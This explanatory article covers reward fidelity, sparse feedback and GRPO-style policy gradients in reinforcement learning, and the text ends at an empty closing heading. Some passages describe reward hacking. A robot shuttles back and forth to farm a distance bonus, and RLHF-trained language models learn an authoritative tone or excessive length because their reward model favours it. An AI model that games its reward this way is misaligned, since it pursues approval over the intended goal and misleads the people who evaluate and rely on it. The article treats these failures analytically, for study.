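# Reward fidelity and feedback density in reinforcement learning, and the turn to learned reward and value estimates

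## What does a reinforcement learner learn from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and changes so that high scores become more likely. In supervised learning, a program instead trains on examples of correct answers. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play board games and control robots, and more recently to train the language models behind chatbots.

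The program learns about its goal only from the score, or reward, which can fail in two ways. It can go up for behaviour the designer does not want, or it can carry too little information about which behaviour was better, as when a program makes thousands of decisions and receives one score at the end. Much recent research tries to fix one of these problems, while an older line of work tries to teach the program how its surroundings behave.

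### The basic terms

A robot has to cross a room from the door to a charging dock on the far wall, with a table in the way. The floor is divided into tiles. The *state* is the tile the robot is on, and an *action* is a move towards a neighbouring tile. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes after each action. Usually the robot ends up where it steered, but on a polished patch its wheels may slip and carry it a tile too far.

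After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule the designer chooses, such as 20 points for reaching the dock and minus 1 for every move. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and learning means adjusting them. The policy has to choose actions partly at random, because the robot gets no reward to learn from for an action it never tries.

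One complete attempt is a *rollout*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. A robot that reaches the dock in nine moves has a return of 20 − 9 = 11. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes *k* steps later by γ^*k*, where γ is a number slightly below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with a single final reward of 1 and a γ of 0.99. An agent that needs 15 steps collects 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps collects 0.84. Discounting therefore favours the quicker route even when moves carry no penalty.

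States, actions, dynamics and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

In the textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent starts with a list of possible states and a list of possible actions, but no information about the dynamics or the reward function. One example is a small game on 25 squares, with prizes that appear in the corners, monsters that damage the agent, and a repair station. The agent can be on any square, damaged or undamaged, and the prize can be in one of the four corners or absent, which makes 25 × 2 × 5 = 250 states. The learner gets only a state number between 1 and 250, four possible actions and a stream of rewards, whereas a human player sees monsters and prizes.

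### Three things to learn besides the policy

An agent may also learn the dynamics, the reward function or the value of states, and each answers a different question.

The dynamics determine what happens next when the robot takes an action. A learned model of them predicts the next tile, including slips, but not whether that tile is a good place to be. The reward function scores how good the result was. The designer often writes it as a few lines of code. When a person judges the results, developers may train a *reward model* to predict the score that person would give.

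A state's value is the return expected from it if the learner keeps following its policy. Reward and value can differ widely in the same state. In the monster game, the repair station has a high value even though visiting it earns no reward by itself. The learner sees no use for the station until it learns from experience that damage reduces later rewards.

Suppose the robot is back at the door, its wheels hold, and it only has to choose a side of the table. Going right takes nine moves and gives a return of 11, while going left takes eleven moves and gives a return of 9. For a policy that picks each side half the time, the value of being at the door is 10. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state, so going right has an advantage of +1 and going left has an advantage of −1. Both value and advantage depend on the policy as well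 as the room. If the robot always goes right, the door has a value of 11 and going right has an advantage of zero.

Someone who knows the dynamics and reward function of a small problem can calculate the state values and the best policy without further trial and error. State values alone are not enough to choose an action, as Murphy points out, because one must also know which action leads to the best next state. The usual solution is to learn the value of each state-action pair, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). Subtracting the state's value, *V*(*s*), from *Q*(*s*, *a*) gives the advantage.

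This gives the field its main division. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *model-based* learning as first estimating the dynamics from experience, usually with the reward function, and then planning with the estimate. The main advantage is that the agent needs less data, because it can try actions in the learned model instead of in the real environment.

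*Model-free* learning adjusts the policy, or the values, directly from the rewards that actions earned. It doesn't estimate how the environment responds to actions, such as how wheels slip, but it may need a great many real attempts to find a good policy.

In "model-based" and "model-free", "model" means a model of the dynamics. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) makes the same distinction. A system with a learned reward model or a *critic* (a learned model that estimates value) is still model-free if it has no model of the dynamics to plan with.

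### The policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy gradient methods, a model-free family whose classic member is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. The procedure is short. Run the current policy and record every state, action and reward. For each action taken, work out which small change to the parameters would make that action more probable in that state. Then move the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to a weight. A positive weight pushes the action's probability up and a negative weight pushes it down. In symbols:

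$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, *J* is the expected return, and π_θ(*a_t* | *s_t*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a_t* in state *s_t*. ∇_θ is the direction of parameter change in which a quantity rises fastest, and 𝔼 is an average over rollouts of the current policy. Without the logarithm, common actions would have more influence on the update merely because the policy samples them more often.

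The simplest weight *w_t* is the return of the whole rollout. A slightly better one, the *reward-to-go*, leaves out the rewards that came before the action, since an action cannot affect the past. Murphy derives this version, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

The environment's dynamics do not appear in the formula. The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's probabilities for actions and the environment's probabilities for next states. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the environment's terms have a gradient of zero. The dynamics still affect rollouts, since slipping wheels change where the robot goes, but the learner can sample those effects without being able to predict them. Any preference for one action over another has to come through *w_t*.

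### Why subtracting a baseline helps

The return is a noisy weight. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes REINFORCE as correct on average but so variable from sample to sample that learning can be slow. The standard way to reduce this variation is to subtract a *baseline*, a reference level *b*, from the return.

For example, suppose the robot at the door has a policy with one parameter, where higher values make "right" more probable, and it is currently equally likely to go left or right. With the usual logistic policy, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for going right and −0.5 for going left.

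| Route sampled | Return | Push on the parameter, no baseline | Push with a baseline of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 11 | 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Left | 9 | 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5 | (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5 |
| Average | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a baseline, a robot that happens to go left receives a strong push towards going left again, simply because 9 is a positive number. Only over many attempts do the pushes of 5.5 and −4.5 average out to the correct 0.5. With the baseline, each attempt gives 0.5 by itself. (The noise vanishes completely only because nothing else in the example is random.)

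The average survives because probabilities sum to 1. Any change to the parameters that makes some actions more probable must make others less probable by the same total, so the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the policy's own actions, is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Subtracting *b* leaves the average update unchanged because *b* is multiplied by zero. This holds for any *b* that does not depend on the sampled action, but some choices increase the noise. A baseline of 100 would give the robot pushes of −44.5 and +45.5, which still average 0.5 but are far noisier than with no baseline. A good choice is the value of the state, which is the 10 used earlier. The weight then becomes an estimate of the advantage, and much of the work on sparse reward is about estimating the advantage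 well.

### Text as a sequence of actions

Text generation by a language model fits the scheme closely. The model writes one *token*, a word or a piece of one, at a time. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. The policy is the language model itself, since it already outputs a probability for every possible next token. A rollout is one complete response.

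The dynamics of text generation are simple. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the transition as deterministic, since the next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. Anyone can compute that state, whereas the robot's designer may not know how a polished floor behaves. There are a great many possible states, however. Even with the smaller vocabulary, there are more than a billion ways to continue a text by two tokens. Once the model talks with a user or runs a program, the appending rule is no longer enough to predict the next state, because user replies and program outputs also enter the text.

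In the formal setup of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the reward is zero at every token except the last, a special token that ends the response. The reward at that token is the score for the whole response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a *verifier*, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known solution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences. Responses are finite, so rewards are usually not discounted.

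### The GRPO weight

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, call widely used in RLVR, gets its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics. For each prompt the current model writes a group of responses, 64 per question in that paper. Response *i*, with reward *R_i*, then gets the weight

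$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where *R̄* is the mean reward of the group and σ_R its standard deviation. All tokens of a response share this weight. The group mean takes over the job of a critic, which *DeepSeekMath* describes as typically a second network of about the policy's size, and one that is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last token has a score.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0). The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The successes lie 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The positive weights add up to +3.46 and the negative weights to −3.46. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the group size,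 eight, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by seven gives weights of +1.62 and −0.54.

Rare outcomes get larger weights. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its weight would have been +2.65, and each of the seven failures would have had a weight of −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

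The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on what the model sampled. Han and Hu show that this only shrinks the update by a constant factor of (*G* − 1)/*G*, where *G* is the size of the group, compared with a baseline that averages only the *other* responses. For a successful response in the example, the other seven attempts have a mean reward of 1/7, so the success is 0.857 above that baseline, and 7/8 of 0.857 is the 0.75 found before. A slightly larger step size makes up the difference. Their result covers only the subtraction of the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the balance between prompts, because it enlarges the updates from groups in which nearly all attempts had the same outcome.

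The full algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* adds two restraints on these weights. It limits how much a change in any one token's probability can count in an update, and it penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Neither restraint distinguishes good tokens from bad ones within a response. Singh and colleagues point out that if a solution sets a problem up correctly but slips in the last step, its good steps are penalized along with the bad one. In the group of eight, every token in that solution would carry the same weight of −0.58.

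## What are reward fidelity and feedback density?

*Reward fidelity* is how closely the reward used in training matches the reward the designer wants. *Feedback density* is how much the reward distinguishes better from worse behaviour. Neither term is standard. Researchers mostly write about reward accuracy or *misspecification* when they mean fidelity, and reward *sparsity* when they mean a lack of density.

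A learner with unlimited attempts will eventually find good behaviour from a faithful but sparse reward, as long as it keeps trying every action. If the reward is unfaithful, though, more attempts can make the learner better at the wrong thing.

### Fidelity, noise and bias

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the training reward a *proxy* for the true reward. They call a proxy misspecified whenever it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true reward. The values can differ, since doubling every reward doesn't change the order.

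Another measure of fidelity is the size of the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages the absolute difference between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Fidelity on this measure changes as the policy changes. A reward model may score ordinary answers accurately but fail on unusual ones that a policy finds after long training, because the reward model's training data contained few like them.

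Even a proxy that ranks outcomes correctly can rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three routes have true values of 0, 4 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10. Always taking the middle route earns a proxy score of 9, while splitting evenly between the worst and best routes averages 5. The true values of these policies are 4 and 5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. If policies may mix actions in any proportion, almost the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, such as a constant reward.

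Errors in the reward can be noise or bias. The robot from the previous section gets a return of 11 for going around the table on the right and 9 for going around it on the left. If a faulty sensor adds or subtracts 5 at random, the left route will sometimes score higher, but the averages stay at 11 and 9. This is *reward noise*, and the robot can average it out over more attempts. If the sensor instead misses three of the moves on the left side, the left route scores 12 every time. This is *reward bias*, and the robot will learn to go left however many attempts it makes.

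A reward can be biased in several ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a 2022 classification by Pan and colleagues that distinguishes misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A misweighted reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for hitting the table. A reward with an ontological error measures a substitute, such as the brightness of the dock's lamp instead of the distance to the dock. A reward with a scope error covers too little, for instance by counting collisions in only half the room.

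### Density within and between rollouts

Feedback density can refer to feedback *between* rollouts or *within* a rollout. In the group of eight attempts at a problem, the outcome reward gives feedback between rollouts by separating the two successes from the six failures. It gives no feedback within a rollout, because every token of a response gets the same weight.

Feedback within a rollout can partly replace extra rollouts. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures density as the number of step rewards per rollout, and tests 0, 1, 3 and 8, with all step rewards coming from a learned model. Doubling the step rewards per rollout while halving the number of rollouts changed the loss by at most half a percentage point. This result comes from one testbed, and the paper does not claim a general law for density.

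A tempting way to measure density is to count the steps with a non-zero reward. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, show why it fails. Take any sparse task and add the same constant to every reward. Now every step has a non-zero reward, and the learner knows no more than before. (The argument needs rollouts of equal length. In the robot's room, 2 extra points per move would raise the nine-move route to 29 and the eleven-move route to 31, so the robot would learn to take the long way round.)

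They propose to measure how much information an action carries about the return that follows it:

$$I(A;Z\mid S)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(Z\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z\mid s)\big)\right]$$

*Z* is the return from state *s* onwards. *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of returns after action *a* differs from the distribution of returns over all the policy's actions in that state. If a robot at the door picks each side half the time, and the returns are exactly 11 and 9, the result is 1 bit, because the choice of side determines the return. If instead the only reward is 1 point for docking, and a clumsy robot docks in 12 of 10,000 attempts after starting right and 8 of 10,000 after starting left, the first move carries about 0.00003 bits of information about the return. Arumugam and colleagues call a task *information-sparse* if this quantity, averaged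 over the states visited, is close to zero for every policy the learner might start with.

The measure is exact but hard to use, because computing it requires the whole distribution of returns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise treats the "informativeness" of a reward as something designers want but struggle to quantify. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023) use a rougher test in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call a task sparse if a policy that picks actions uniformly at random has almost no chance of receiving a reward.

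Sparse reward also differs from delayed reward, though papers often confuse them. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when reward is delayed, actions may still change the outcome often, but only later. In a sparse task, the agent's actions rarely change the outcome at all.

### Four combinations

Fidelity and density can vary independently. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides small artificial tasks in which an experimenter can set reward density and reward noise separately. A reward's accuracy and the variance of its scores are also separate properties in a theorem on reward models. Rewards used in practice include all four combinations of high or low fidelity with high or low density.

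| Reward | Fidelity | Feedback within a rollout | Feedback between rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a Go game | High | None before the end | Win or loss |
| Points in a well-chosen video game | High | Points throughout play | Different totals |
| Hand-made distance bonus for a robot | Low | A bonus for each approach | Totals that may rank attempts wrongly |
| One preference-model score for a long answer | Low | None before the end | A graded score, partly for the wrong qualities |

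The only aim in Go is to win, so the result is a faithful reward, but there is just one result for a couple of hundred moves. Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University, in *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes rewards in games as "unambiguous, accurate, and plentiful", in contrast to human feedback. In Go, rewards are plentiful across games, because a program can play itself without limit, but not within each game.

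In a video game such as *Space Invaders*, the player scores points throughout play, shortly after the shots that earned them. Points are a faithful reward if the designer wants a high score, but they are dense only if the game awards them often. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early deep-learning agent DQN never scored above zero during training, according to Catacora Ocana and colleagues.

A distance bonus is dense and easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot gets 3 extra points whenever a move brings it closer to the dock, on top of the usual minus 1 per move. Stepping away and back earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. A robot that shuttles like this for 100 moves collects 50 points, while driving straight to the dock in nine moves earns at most 11 + 27 = 38 points.

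*Potential-based shaping* can fix the bonus without making it less frequent. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses this 1999 method, which adds γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*) to the reward for a move from state *s* to state *s*′. φ could be a number that rises towards the dock. With no discounting, moving away subtracts exactly as much reward as moving back adds, so shuttling gains nothing, and the best policy stays the same as without the bonus.

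An agent may learn poorly even when it receives a reward at every state. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares two such reward functions and finds that learning is much slower with the one that makes the best action worth only slightly more than the other actions.

The last case is the usual one in RLHF, where a single score has to represent everything people care about in a long answer. Wang and colleagues describe policies that learn to produce whatever reliably wins approval, such as an authoritative tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. Although the score is sparse within an answer, it distinguishes between answers more finely than a pass or fail would, since two answers rarely get the same number.

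### Why density alone does not predict difficulty

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density by treating a task as a network, with a point for every state and an arrow for every possible transition. If *E* is the set of all arrows and *E*⁺ the set of arrows that pay more than the base reward, usually zero, the density is

$$\mathcal{D}=\frac{|E^+|}{|E|}$$

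Adding a constant to every reward raises the base too, so it doesn't change this density.

They then test whether a denser task is easier. Their example is a grid of 25 squares with 101 possible moves, three of which lead to the exit and give a reward, so the density is 3/101, or 2.97%. Disabling four unrewarded moves raises it to 3/97, or 3.09%. Yet an agent moving at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often as the density rose, because the disabled moves had helped it get there.

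This refutes the rule that denser feedback always means less difficulty. It is weak evidence for anything broader, because the density changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point and the agent was not learning.

Their experiments on subgoals are more convincing. A *bottleneck* is a smallest set of arrows whose removal cuts every path from start to goal, so the agent has to use one of them to reach the goal. It has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of its arrows gives more than the base reward. The test task is a cooperative game in which four agents have to get past coloured lasers. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earns 1 point, and getting past a laser earns nothing.

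Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms on this game for 4 million steps. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to find and use subgoals, but neither did better than VDN, which does not use subgoals. The subgoal methods completed the task when the reward included a shaping bonus for each agent's first crossing of each laser.

The bonus both adds rewards and puts them in a useful place, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two mattered. In a second experiment, on a smaller map with two lasers, the researchers kept the density fixed and gave the bonus between zero and four steps after the crossing. Over 30 runs per setting, the agents learned better policies the sooner the bonus came. The timing of the reward therefore matters even at a fixed density, at least in this game. Arumugam and colleagues' measure fits this result better than a count of rewarded transitions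 does, because crossing a laser carries almost no information about the return if an agent early in training hardly ever gets from there to the exit.

### Both faults in one task

In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) study programs that learn to answer questions about tables. Given a medal table and the question of which nation won the most silver medals, the program writes a short database query. It gets a reward of 1 if the query returns the right nation and 0 otherwise.

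The reward is sparse because very few of the possible queries return the right answer. It is also unfaithful, which the paper calls *underspecified*. A query for the nation with the most *gold* medals also earns full reward, since the USA happens to lead in both, and so does a query for the nation at the top of the ranking.

This is a fault of fidelity, because the learner can settle on the gold-medal query and have no reward left to gain. It could also be called low density, since the reward doesn't distinguish a correct query from one that gets the right answer by luck. A second table in which different nations lead in gold and silver would show that the gold-medal query is wrong. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues expect the problem to be less severe in tasks that check each program against several examples.

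The researchers used a maze to measure the damage from lucky successes. A blind agent had to follow written directions to a goal on a 7 × 7 grid with 14 deadly traps, and it got a reward only for reaching the goal. They gave the agent a correct path for every training maze so that it didn't have to find one itself. In one condition, they also added lucky paths, which reached the goal without following the directions.

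| Training paths and reward | Success in new mazes |
|---|---|
| Correct paths only | 92.6% |
| Lucky paths added | 69.8% |
| Lucky paths added, with a learned extra reward | 74.5% |

The lucky paths lowered performance by almost 23 percentage points, though the size of the drop depends on how many the researchers planted. All the agents solved nearly 100% of the training mazes, so the drop didn't show in the training score. The extra reward, which the researchers tuned for performance on separate mazes, recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

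On real table questions, the remedy for each fault improved accuracy. Better search for successful queries raised test accuracy on the WikiSQL dataset from 72.4% to 74.2%, and adding the learned reward raised it to 74.8%. On WikiTableQuestions, better search added 0.4 percentage points and the learned reward added another 0.8.

### Difficulties outside both axes

Some tasks stay hard even when the reward is faithful and informative. One reason is *partial observation*, where the agent doesn't see everything it needs to choose well. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this problem in a test where the agent sees one of two signals at the first step and must report it at the last. A random guess is right half the time, so rewards vary between rollouts and provide ample feedback. DQN, which had no working memory, learned nothing once the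 test was longer than one step. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, coped with tests of up to 30 steps, exactly the span covered by its training procedure, and fell to chance on longer ones.

Catacora Ocana and colleagues list other features that make sparse tasks harder and have little to do with the reward itself. These include moving distractions such as leaves in a breeze, cliffs that an agent can't climb back up, and layouts that change between attempts. Rajan and colleagues add irrelevant inputs and the form of the observations, since learning from images can be harder than learning from a list of coordinates.

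Exploration can also fail when rewards are frequent and correct. In Osband and colleagues' "deep sea" test, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with *N* rows and drops one row per step. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/*N* and each move to the left carries none, but moving right every time earns 1 point. An agent that moves at random earns this point with probability 2^−*N*, or once in 1,024 attempts for ten rows. By Arumugam and colleagues' formula, each of its moves on the ten-row grid carries about 0.27 bits of information, thousands of times more than the clumsy robot's first move, but nearly all of that information favours going left, away from the 1-point reward.

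## How much does one reward at the end of an attempt teach?

A combination lock with ten steps and four choices at each step has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens at the end, random search takes about a million attempts on average. If the lock instead clicks after every right choice, each step takes at most four tries, for a total of at most 40.

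Both signals are completely faithful, so the difference comes entirely from density. The gap grows with the length of the lock, since an eleventh step would quadruple the random search but add at most four choices to the search with clicks. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a similar exponential gap exists in reinforcement learning between learners that get one reward per rollout and learners that get feedback at each step. But the lock is a worst case, because a combination with nine right choices earns no more than one with none. The paper also gives an algorithm that can learn efficiently from whole-rollout rewards when the task has a more helpful structure.

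### The information in a pass or a fail

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rare events carry more information than common ones. If *p* is the *pass rate*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, the average information in one pass/fail reward is

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

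At a pass rate of 0.5, a pass and a fail each carry 1 bit, so the average per attempt is 1 bit, the maximum for any pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.01, a pass carries 6.64 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts, and a fail carries 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits. It is the same at a pass rate of 0.99, where fails are rare instead of passes.

For the lock, *p* is one in 1,048,576, and a random attempt provides about 0.00002 bits. Specifying the combination takes log₂(4^10) = 20 bits, so at that rate learning it takes roughly a million attempts, which agrees with the simple count.

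A teacher who shows the learner the right answer gives it log₂(1/*p*) bits each time, where *p* is the learner's pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.01 that is 6.64 bits, 82 times as much as the average attempt with a pass/fail reward. The two are equal at 0.5, and above that the pass/fail reward gives more (0.47 bits against 0.15 at a pass rate of 0.9). This advantage is limited because a learner may spend most of its training at low pass rates. Going from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 100 takes three tenfold improvements, and going from there to one in two takes fewer than two. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of training, most of the training happens where a pass/fail reward gives almost no information.

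The teacher's advantage also depends on having a source of right answers other than the learner's own attempts. If the trainer has to find them among those attempts, a pass rate of 0.01 means it takes about 100 attempts to get one example, which provides 6.64 bits. That is 0.066 bits per attempt, slightly less than the pass/fail reward provides.

### Groups with nothing to compare

At low pass rates, GRPO loses many of its updates altogether, because it learns nothing from a group whose responses all pass or all fail. When the attempts are independent, the probability of such an empty group of eight is

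$$P(\text{empty})=p^8+(1-p)^8$$

With eight responses per group, about 92% of groups are empty at a pass rate of 0.01 (0.99^8), half at about 0.083, and 0.8% at 0.5 (2/256). Larger groups are empty less often. But with 64 responses, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, 53% of groups are still empty at a pass rate of 0.01, and each group takes eight times as much compute to generate.

Groups that aren't empty also differ in how much they contribute. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the GRPO update for a prompt equals the difference between the average gradients of its correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight responses, that multiplier is largest at four successes, where it is 0.5. It falls to 0.33 with one success and to zero with none, so most of the drop is between one success and none.

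The average pass rate of a training set can hide the problem. If a model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, its average is 0.5 and every group is empty. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a training run in which the share of empty groups peaked at 85%.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case by collecting 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the reward had practically no effect, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominated the updates. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that training checkpoints with a larger share of problems with no correct response tended to perform worse. This is weak evidence that a lack of correct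 responses causes poor performance, since a weaker model also fails more problems.

### How pretraining made sparse reward usable

Before reinforcement learning, developers take a language model with random parameters and *pretrain* it to predict each next token in a huge body of text. The resulting *base model* already writes grammatical sentences and often reasonable solutions, so some of its attempts succeed.

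The lock shows how much difference this can make. Suppose some earlier training has raised the chance of the right choice at each step:

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Chance of opening the lock | Information per attempt | Empty groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (random) | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00002 bits | 99.999% |
| 0.50 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.011 bits | 99.2% |
| 0.63 | 1 in 102 | 0.08 bits | 92% |
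| 0.93 | 48% | 1.0 bit | 0.8% |

Raising the chance of a correct step from 0.25 to 0.63 makes success on the whole attempt about 10,000 times as likely. The reward is still a single pass or fail at the end, but the learner now succeeds often enough to learn from it.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) derives a similar dependence for a simplified, linear language model. With outcome rewards, the number of rewards the learner needs is inversely proportional to a measure of how likely the base model is to give the right response. For a model that has learned nothing useful, this likelihood can shrink exponentially with response length. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) also analyses the resources that exploration requires in terms of *coverage*, the probability the base model gives to good responses.

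Go programs solved the same problem without pretraining on text. A program that plays against an equally strong copy of itself wins about half its games, so each result provides close to 1 bit of information at any skill level. Maths problems don't get harder as the learner improves, but trainers can choose ones it solves about half the time.

### Information per unit of compute

Even 1 bit is very little information from a long attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining, where the model learns something from every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

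In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the whole response before it gets a reward. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for the first generation of reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, or at most 0.000001 bits per token. By these estimates, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token processed.

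That comparison assumes a pass rate of 0.5. At a pass rate of 0.01, the reward carries about a twelfth as much information, and this reduction is multiplied by the one from long attempts.

John Schulman makes the limit more exact in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from 2025. The direction of a policy gradient update depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so anyone with the model could calculate it without ever seeing the reward. Only the weight, the advantage, depends on the reward, so the update can't contain more information about the reward function than the weight does:

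$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(\text{Adv})\le\log_2 B$$

*G* is the update, *R* is the unknown reward function, and *B* is the number of different values the advantage can take. With a pass/fail weight, *B* is 2 and the limit is 1 bit per rollout, regardless of the length of the response or the number of values in the gradient. A graded reward raises the limit only slowly, since 32 different scores carry at most 5 bits.

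These rewards carry little information in total. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, using 5.3 million rollouts. At 1 bit per rollout, the rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 0.7 megabytes.

### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning has improved reasoning models a great deal, which seems odd if it gets so little information. One reason to be careful is that these figures are all upper limits. Ord points out that a model may learn much less than its training data offers, so a higher limit for pretraining doesn't prove that a model learns more from it. He still expects a gap this large to matter in practice.

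Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of the information in pretraining concerns things of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board (Ord's example), whereas a pass/fail reward carries information only about success at the task.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues to train a pretrained model on example solutions. The model has to imitate every token of an example, because nothing marks which features made the solution correct and which are just the writer's habits. When trained with rewards, the model tries many different solutions. Helpful features are repeatedly associated with success, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. Random variation between responses adds noise to the update, but it doesn't consistently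 push the model towards one writer's style.

The most important reason, though, is probably that pretraining has already supplied most of what the model needs. Specifying the lock's combination from scratch takes 20 bits, but if earlier training has narrowed it down to two equally likely candidates, a single attempt shows which is correct. Similarly, a model may know how to solve a problem but usually answer too quickly, and a few bits could be enough to teach it to write longer solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation of their results.

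Training with one reward per attempt can make a model use a skill more reliably, but it should struggle to teach a new language or a large body of facts, because these take far more bits to specify than the rewards provide. Developers therefore often add *mid-training* first, in which the model learns from examples that resemble the later tasks. This raises the pass rate and leaves less for the model to learn from rewards.

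The argument that the bits are about the right thing also assumes a faithful reward. In the medal-table task, the gold-medal query also passed. A pass there carries just as many bits by the entropy formula, but the learner can't tell from them which query is right.

### What researchers have tested

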